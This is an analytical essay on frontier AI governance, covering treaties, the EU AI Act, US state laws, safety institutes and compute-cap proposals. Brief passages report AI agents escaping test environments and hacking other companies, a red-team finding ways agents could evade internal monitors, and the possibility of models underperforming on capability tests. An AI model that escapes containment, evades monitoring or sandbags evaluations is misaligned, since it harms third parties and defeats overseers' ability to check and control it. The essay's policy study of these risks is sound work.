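The signatories have chosen different ways to cover companies, though Overheid.nl lists declarations by only three. Norway will apply the convention's main chapters to companies, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures", which the listing does not yet specify. The United States made no declaration when it signed under President Biden, and the Trump administration has shown no interest in ratifying. If the United States did ratify, the convention's federal clause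 would let it limit its duties to the federal government and merely encourage the states to act, but it is the states that have passed frontier AI laws.

### The UN, Shanghai and the weapons talks

The other international efforts have produced meetings and institutions, but so far no binding rules for AI developers. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. Their mandate excludes military AI. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

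The Dialogue, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and other groups, began in Geneva in July 2026 and moves to New York in 2027. It cannot adopt binding rules, and some governments want to keep it that way. On 8 July Albert Rösti, a Swiss minister, said international AI governance is good if it is "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026).

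Switzerland will also host the next in a series of AI summits, in Geneva in June 2027. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reports that the Swiss government opposed a parliamentary motion to use the summit to start work on a binding agreement on severe AI risks, though it shares part of the concern.

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and offered Shanghai as its headquarters. By July 2026, 29 states had joined. Chinese officials described its purposes as joint research, help for developing countries, and closer alignment of national rules and technical standards, which a government without an AI law could easily accept. Its members make up about 15 per cent of the UN's membership, so it is still closer in size to the AI convention than to the UN bodies. If it writes standards, countries without their own experts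 may adopt them, as many governments adopted the Budapest Convention's wording without joining it.

Military AI has the longest record of international talks. In 2014, parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers, began discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven non-binding principles, including one that humans remain responsible for decisions to use such weapons. A group of experts then had until the review conference of November 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement. The conference ended without a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

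The parties decide by consensus, so a few governments can block a mandate most others want, as one government did with the biological weapons protocol in 2001. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for more talks on the subject. Supporters of a treaty could take the issue to the Assembly, which decides by vote, but the states with the most advanced weapons might then stay out.

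The United States made a national rule on autonomous weapons first. Since 2012 a Pentagon directive has required these weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and certain systems need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive binds only the American military, and the Pentagon can change it on its own. A treaty soon followed Nixon's order against biological weapons, but the November 2026 conference did not produce an international counterpart to the directive.

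### Who has the authority to regulate developers

The EU has the broadest legal authority over frontier AI. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had duties on documentation and copyright. Makers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes such a risk when a model's training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, evaluating models itself, restricting their sale and fining companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

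The AI Act already faces its first serious test. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other organizations' systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so the dispute may depend on whether a test counts as one once an agent gets out of the test environment. The AI convention would raise a similar question if it were in force. Its wording looks somewhat better suited to the case, because it covers any testing that could interfere with human rights.

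In the United States, some states have passed frontier AI laws, but Congress has not. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration. The act sets a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require yearly independent audits, the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

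These laws mostly require companies to write down their plans and report what went wrong. California cannot withhold permission to release a model, and its law may not cover every leading model. The law defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including later adjustments. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year used fewer operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

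The threshold could become outdated, like the nickel formula in the law of the sea. California's law requires officials to recommend updates to its definitions every year, but the legislature has to pass them. The EU is better prepared, because the Commission can change the EU's threshold itself and can also designate a model that falls below it. Similar adjustments kept the ozone treaty up to date.

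In early December 2026, Congress had three major AI proposals before it, none of which was law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

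Until one of them passes, federal policy relies on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The accord is voluntary, like the Commerce Department's space certificate. An administration can arrange either one in months, but it cannot punish a company that leaves.

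China regulates AI through the Cyberspace Administration, the agency that controls online content. Its 2022 rules cover recommendation algorithms, and its 2023 rules cover generative AI services offered to the public. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and must register with the agency, which had recorded 346 generative AI services by March 2025. The agency can therefore keep a chatbot off the market, which no American state can do. But the rules mainly govern the content that services provide to users, and they exempt models that companies develop but don't offer to the public. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

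### Who can test a model

An agency can make little use of its authority if it cannot judge what companies tell it. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, had more than 125 staff in 2025. Only some of them work on the safety of the most advanced models, and they also have to write guidance and help national authorities. The Office can hire outside experts to carry out evaluations.

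Britain has put more of its effort into technical knowledge. It set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on a £100 million task force, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. By then it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In December 2026 the institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The tests had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error had given the models extra starting access. The result supported OpenAI's decision to give both models its highest rating for cyber risk. Few other governments could have checked that rating, but the institute needs companies' agreement to get access and cannot stop a release.

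The American counterpart is much smaller, although most of the leading AI companies are American. Congress provided up to $10 million in 2024 for a new AI Safety Institute within the government's standards agency. At 2025 exchange rates, the British institute's yearly budget was roughly eight times as large. The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It has had dozens of staff and works through voluntary agreements with developers.

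Governments have therefore divided expertise and legal power much as the United States did for the private rocket launch of 1982. The British institute has skilled testers but cannot regulate. California has a law but no comparable laboratory. The European Commission has the strongest powers but is still building up the staff to use them.

The companies hold much of the knowledge, since they have the models, the training records and the logs of what their agents do. The outsiders who examine these are usually private evaluators. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found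 most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That reason is plausible, but a government that relied on the published version would have had to trust METR's judgement.

Private evaluators have also found faults that no public authority was in a position to find. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports several ways an agent could avoid the monitors. It also reports that, when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and reward. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

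Both companies have since made the arrangement more regular. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have employee-like access, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

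Evaluators invited by AI companies are only partly comparable to bank examiners. A bank examiner works for a public authority that can order the bank to change its conduct and that the bank cannot dismiss, while a company that invites an evaluator can limit what the evaluator sees or end the arrangement. Nauru depends on a mining company's data in a similar way. The audits required in Illinois from 2028 and the outside auditors under the White House accord could bring AI oversight closer to bank examination, but the companies will choose and pay the accord's auditors, and state officials will still need people who can tell a good audit from a poor one.

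## The dispute over which should come first for frontier AI

Researchers and campaigners disagree about what governments should do first about frontier AI. Some want a treaty soon to cap the computing power companies may use to train a model. Others prefer a broad convention, with detailed duties added later. Still others expect governments to act together only after something has gone badly wrong. Another proposal is for countries to regulate at home to a common standard and restrict trade with those that do not. Most of this work was written before 2026, and events have since tested some of its claims.

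### A treaty that caps training

The fullest treaty text is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would probably kill everyone. The draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. It would limit further training of an existing model to 10^23 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from a new International Superintelligence Agency. The agency would have 30 days to respond, or longer if it asked for more time, and silence would count as approval.

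The drafters argue that a company or country that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, and that a dangerous model trained in one country threatens people in all of them. They also doubt that the evidence will become much clearer before it is too late to act. Much of their argument depends on how large one thinks the risk is. A government that mainly worries about fraud or lost jobs has little reason to accept a cap this low.

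A cap on computing power would not stop progress by itself, because companies keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of operations. The draft therefore also restricts research that makes training more efficient, and would require each party to punish people in its territory who did or published research the agency banned. That would be hard to reconcile with free speech in many countries. In 1979 the US government tried to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

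The draft would also let parties take "Protective Actions", including sabotage and military strikes on data centres, against any state that seemed about to build superintelligence, even one that had not joined. The drafters rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. Most governments read that right as covering only an armed attack that has happened or is about to happen, so a training run would qualify only if one already accepts the book's argument.

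The draft handles the risk of outdated numbers better than the nickel formula in the law of the sea does. The agency's director-general could change the cap immediately for 30 days, and a majority of a 15-member council could then keep the change in force. This resembles the ozone treaty's adjustments. But the United States and China would each have one vote and no veto over the size of the models their companies may build, and neither has accepted such an arrangement for a technology it considers strategic.

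Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how a compute cap would end. Finke reviewed agreements on nuclear arms, warships, biological weapons, climate and ozone, and found that none specifies the conditions under which it would have served its purpose and could lapse. Their provisions on ending mainly cover how a dissatisfied state can leave. Finke recommends a five-year cap. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for raising it, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. A party could also withdraw at four months' notice after extraordinary events.

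The default in this plan favours anyone who wants the cap to end. A state could reject every proposed condition, refuse to extend the cap and wait for it to expire. When talks on seabed mining stalled, the two-year rule gave a similar advantage to states that wanted mining. Finke recognizes a related problem, that companies expecting a cap to expire would spend its last months preparing for larger runs.

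The notice period for withdrawal is also difficult to set. Finke chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so signatories could respond if an outsider began to catch up. The draft treaty requires twelve months' notice and would make a departing state give up or disable its large chip clusters. A shorter period lets a state leave and train a banned model soon afterwards. The longer period prevents this only if a government that has decided its supreme interests are at stake still gives up or disables its clusters.

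### A framework first

A framework convention is a treaty that sets general duties and creates institutions, leaving the details to later agreements called protocols. The Council of Europe's AI convention is called a framework convention, but Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, discuss a different treaty that would be open to every state and would not exempt companies or national security. They argue that governments could agree on it despite their differences, because vague duties are easy to accept. A single treaty might also keep the United States and its allies from writing one set of rules while China and developing countries write another. Negotiators would not have to settle technical details before anyone understood them.

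Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that some governments would treat the minimum duty as the most they need to do, and that protocols can take decades. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement took effect 11 and 22 years after the UN climate convention did, and the two main biodiversity protocols took 10 and 21 years. But the Montreal Protocol took effect only four months after the ozone convention. The design alone probably does not explain that speed, since the Antarctic findings and the small number of producers also helped the ozone talks.

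They therefore propose a hybrid, with specific and verifiable duties where states already agree and general duties elsewhere. The treaty would list the protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and would link compliance to market access or a share of AI's benefits. Deadlines are the least convincing of these remedies. The International Seabed Authority missed two deadlines for its mining code because its members still disagreed about mining.

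It is also hard to find matters on which states already agree. In about 2024, Villalobos and Maas gave the example of a ban on highly advanced systems that can plan over long periods. By 2026 the leading companies were selling agents that work alone for hours, so a ban that might have done their business little harm two years earlier would now threaten their main products.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp argue in *Should artificial intelligence governance be centralised?* that one central body would be more efficient and have more political weight, but could be slow and brittle, and that strict rules make it hard to persuade states to join. These trade-offs affect both the framework and the compute treaty. Under the hybrid, states would still face them when negotiating which duties should be specific.

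### Action after a shock

In the 2025 essay *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht doubts that any treaty written in advance will matter. Leicht argues that the United States has most of the leading companies and much of the chip supply, so it can deal with most AI problems through its own institutions and wants little from other countries on the subject. Other governments would not follow a Chinese proposal for fear of losing access to American chips and models. Smaller powers know less about AI than the two countries they would be trying to restrain.

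Governments also change their minds about AI faster than diplomats can negotiate. Leicht cites the EU's AI Act, which began as a technical product-safety law and almost failed once political leaders decided that AI mattered for the economy. Each such change undoes earlier compromises. On this view, governments regulate at home, if at all, and cooperate only when a crisis briefly aligns their interests.

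The AI Act is weaker evidence than Leicht suggests. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and negotiators added them after ChatGPT appeared. The shift in attention nearly kept the law from passing, but it also led to the rules that now matter most for frontier AI.

Leicht's main historical example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy had good reasons for years to stop competing in battleships, but they stopped only when Britain could no longer afford the race and the Americans had little need for more ships. The example supports the claim that costs drive agreement, but it does not show that states limit only what already exists, because the treaty also capped the total tonnage of aircraft carriers, of which navies had only a few. Finke counts it as a limit on technology that states had not yet developed.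 Warships were easy to count because shipyards took years to build them in plain view, although Japan still cheated on their weight. The treaty lasted about fourteen years, until Japan, which had given notice in 1934, left at the end of 1936.

The other example is the Iran nuclear deal of 2015, which limited Iran's nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. Leicht considers it far more effective than most efforts against nuclear proliferation because it was narrow and answered a known danger. But the deal depended on older international rules. After an opposition group exposed Iran's secret work in 2002, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, found Iran in breach of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, as Wasil and colleagues recount. The agency reported Iran to the Security Council, whose sanctions gave Iran a reason to negotiate. The agency's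 inspectors later checked Iran's compliance with the deal.

The end of the Iran nuclear deal also shows the risk of acting without national law. President Obama never asked the Senate to consent to the deal as a treaty, so President Trump could abandon it on his own in 2018. Iran complied at first, then gradually stopped. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and UN sanctions returned that September.

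Recent talks between the United States and China fit Leicht's account fairly well. In September 2026, concerns about catastrophic risk put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping (Atlantic Council, *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI*, 2026). The two governments agreed to a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and to a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The next exchange was due by November (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The agreement followed weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). OpenAI's agents had also escaped a test and hacked another company that July. The result was narrow, bilateral and reactive,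 as Leicht predicted. But Leicht also thought the United States had no interest in such matters beyond hard bargaining, and within about a year its president had put them on a summit agenda.

The incident channel needs domestic reporting rules to support it. The United States has no federal law requiring AI companies to report incidents, so American officials would have to rely on what companies volunteer or what states such as California pass on. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how this would work.

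Leicht offers a forecast rather than a preference, and warns that agreements made in a crisis can be bad, as the Treaty of Versailles was. The essay therefore recommends preparing short, separable proposals that leaders could adopt at a late-night summit, and teaching governments such as India, Germany, Qatar and Switzerland enough about AI to take part. This advice is useful whichever order one prefers, but it does not help if the first serious shock is too large to recover from, which is the fear behind the compute treaty.

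### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes building national and international rules together. States would set up an International AI Organization to check whether each country's regulation of civilian AI and its enforcement met a common minimum standard. Certified countries would ban imports of goods that incorporate AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to sell them specialized chips. To remain certified, a country would have to enforce these trade limits. National regulators would deal with the companies, so firms would not have to reveal their secrets to foreign inspectors. Countries without a regulator could ask the organization to monitor firms for them.

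*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account by three of the same authors, suggests starting with a few major countries and letting the trade limits draw in the rest. Civil aviation offers some support for this. Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration has judged whether other countries' regulators meet international safety standards, and airlines from countries that fail cannot add flights to the United States. The agency downgraded Mexico in 2021, and Mexico regained its rating in 2023 after changing its aviation law. EU privacy law works similarly.

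The import ban is the weak part of the plan, because a customs officer can tell that a refrigerator contains CFCs but not that a factory used an uncertified model to design it. The ozone treaty's members faced the same difficulty with products made using CFCs but not containing them, and in 1993 decided that a ban was not feasible. Limits on chip exports would be easier to apply. Neither measure would have much effect on the United States or China, because smaller countries need American and Chinese models and markets more than those two countries need theirs. The plan also leaves out military AI and assumes that states can first agree on the minimum standard. Trager and colleagues hoped that a summit would lead within six months to agreement on the organization's structure, but three years later the organization does not exist.

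Governments could at least decide which matters are worth the trouble of international rules. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative with a co-author from the Institute for Law & AI, propose four tests:

- whether harm crosses borders;
- whether companies can escape a rule by moving;
- whether some countries lack the capacity to regulate by themselves;
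- whether different national rules would prevent systems or services from working together.

They applied these tests to nine policy areas. The case for international rules was strong for oversight of companies that provide computing power, model testing, incident monitoring, risk management, and labels showing where content came from. It was weaker or mixed for privacy, the origin of training data, bias, and chip distribution. The tests help decide what to regulate internationally, but not when. For example, model testing may well need a common standard, but countries could reach one sooner by comparing what their own institutes have learned.

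### How well the older cases fit

All these authors borrow from earlier treaties, and the earlier cases differ from frontier AI in ways that affect how much they can show.

| Case and date of treaty | Already under way? | Who did it | How easily others could check | Pace of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private spaceflight, 1967 | Barely | One or two firms, under close state control | Launches easily, work in orbit less so | Slow |
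| Biological weapons, 1972 | Yes | A few states | Very hard | Slow at first |
| Seabed mining, 1982 | Only tests | A few consortia | Fairly easily, from ships on the surface | Slow |
| Ozone, 1987 | Yes | Perhaps two dozen makers | Easily, from sales records and the air | Slow |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Yes | States, and thousands of plants that could help | Declared stocks easily, hidden ones not | Slow |
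| Cybercrime, 2001 | Yes | Anyone with a computer | Hard | Fast |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | Yes | A handful of leading companies | Data centres easily, what they compute not | Very fast |

Governments could agree on rules for space companies and seabed mining partly because hardly anyone had a stake in either. Frontier AI no longer has that advantage, because companies have invested heavily in it and governments treat the leading models as strategic. Superintelligence may still have it, because nobody has built it. But nobody knows how much training would produce superintelligence, so the draft treaty has to ban training that companies already do.

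As in the ozone case, a few companies lead the industry, so regulating at the source is practical. But CFC makers expected to profit from substitutes, while a company told to train smaller models has no substitute to sell. Once someone publishes a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, anyone with enough chips can run it, and regulators lose the advantage of dealing with a few firms.

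Nuclear weapons are the most common comparison. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on it and lists the usual objections. Nuclear weapons have a narrow purpose, while AI is useful almost everywhere. Software is harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead the field, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Hatz replies that the differences can themselves be instructive, for example by showing why a copy of the International Atomic Energy Agency would not work for AI. This is reasonable, but it supports using nuclear history as a source of warnings more than as a model for a treaty.

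One warning is that a treaty can seem unfair to a country that is behind. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear materials under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to preserve the American lead. China could see the draft compute treaty the same way, because it limits new training but does not appear to stop companies from running the models they already have. According to Finke, American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

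Nuclear history is also poor evidence for starting with a treaty. The United States created a national agency with control over nuclear material in 1946, states set up the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. The compute treaty proposal acknowledges that the Non-Proliferation Treaty could rely on an existing agency, while a compute treaty would have to create one.

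Some researchers have proposed an AI organization modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite system that the United States developed through Comsat in the 1960s. Leicht objects that American governments of that era made concessions to allies in order to lead the non-communist world, and that the present government will not. Events in the 2020s have given this objection a good deal of support, although another administration could change course.

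The space treaty's wording is a further problem. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how a legal rule fails when it relies on a poor stand-in for what lawmakers care about. The Outer Space Treaty forbids placing nuclear weapons "in orbit", but the Soviet Union soon developed a missile that entered an orbital path and came down before completing a full circle, which the wording did not cover. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a better ban in 1979. Similarly, a 1992 American act on home recording defined digital music copies so narrowly that it did not apply to the first MP3 players.

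The number of training operations is a stand-in of this kind, since lawmakers care about what a model can do. The cybercrime convention instead defines acts, such as breaking into a computer, without mentioning particular tools, and its list of offences is still in use after 25 years of technical change. Finke considers the equivalent for AI, a ban on models with certain abilities, such as copying themselves without human help. Such a rule would age better than a compute cap, but governments would need reliable tests of those abilities, and a company could train its model to do badly on the tests.

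### Keeping a compute cap at home

If a country with several large data centres joined a treaty that used the draft's limit of 10^24 operations, its government would need several things before it could comply.

A national law capping training would first need a definition of a training run that a court could apply. The draft defines one as any computation that adjusts a model's parameters, and it counts operations in a way that stops companies from hiding work by using less precise arithmetic. Lawmakers would still have to close some gaps. A company could use one model to write the training data for another, and that computation seems to fall outside the count because it adjusts no parameters. The limit on further training also seems to apply to each run rather than to the total, so a company might split the work into several runs. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the cap applies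 to a local company that rents chips abroad, a question similar to one the Outer Space Treaty left open.

The government would then need to know where the chips are. The draft covers any cluster of connected chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each state would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them to declared sites and send the agency a register of locations and serial numbers. The state would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until the agency certified their destruction. Customs records could show how many chips entered the country but not who has them now, so officials would need a legal power to demand sales records from dealers and data centres. Trager and colleagues recommended exploring a registry of chip owners,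 with a unique number for each chip, as early as 2023.

The time clusters would take to reach each limit explains the 16-chip line. The table gives these times for clusters running without pause at the draft's rating of 990 trillion operations per second per H100. Real training runs use only part of a chip's capacity and would take perhaps two or three times as long.

| Cluster | 10^22 (must report) | 10^23 (limit on further training) | 10^24 (cap) |
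|---|---|---|---|
| 16 chips | 7 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 100,000 chips | 2 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |

An undeclared cluster just under the line is therefore too slow to break the main cap in any useful time, though it could break the limit on further training within months. A large data centre could break the main cap in one night. Yearly visits, which work for chemical plants, would reveal little. The draft therefore requires continuous checks, such as resident inspectors, cameras, power measurements, and rerunning some of the declared work on the agency's own machines to see whether the results match.

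International inspectors would do part of this work, but the state would also need its own officials to read training code, recognize false declarations and look for undeclared clusters. Few governments employ as many such people as Britain does at its AI Security Institute. Inspectors would also need a legal right to enter private buildings. The draft gives a state 24 hours to admit a team to a suspected site, which leaves little time to argue about a warrant. National law can also limit the inspections a treaty requires. The American law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

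Penalties would require another statute. The draft expressly requires a national agency, laws and penalties for banned research, but for the cap on training it says only that each state must prohibit and not permit runs above the limit. A government could satisfy this with a small fine that a rich company would treat as a cost. An effective law would probably need fines tied to turnover, personal liability for managers, and a power to shut down a data centre at once, because a fine would not remove a model that already exists.

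Countries without large data centres would have less to do under the treaty, but a company might still store or resell chips there. They would need customs officers who recognize the hardware, and someone would have to pay those officers. These countries would have little reason to hurry, as with chemical weapons laws.

Any legislature would find the 120-day deadline hard to meet, as the slow progress of the American chemical weapons law suggests. To comply with a compute cap from the first day, a country would have to pass its laws, hire its inspectors and start its chip register before ratifying.
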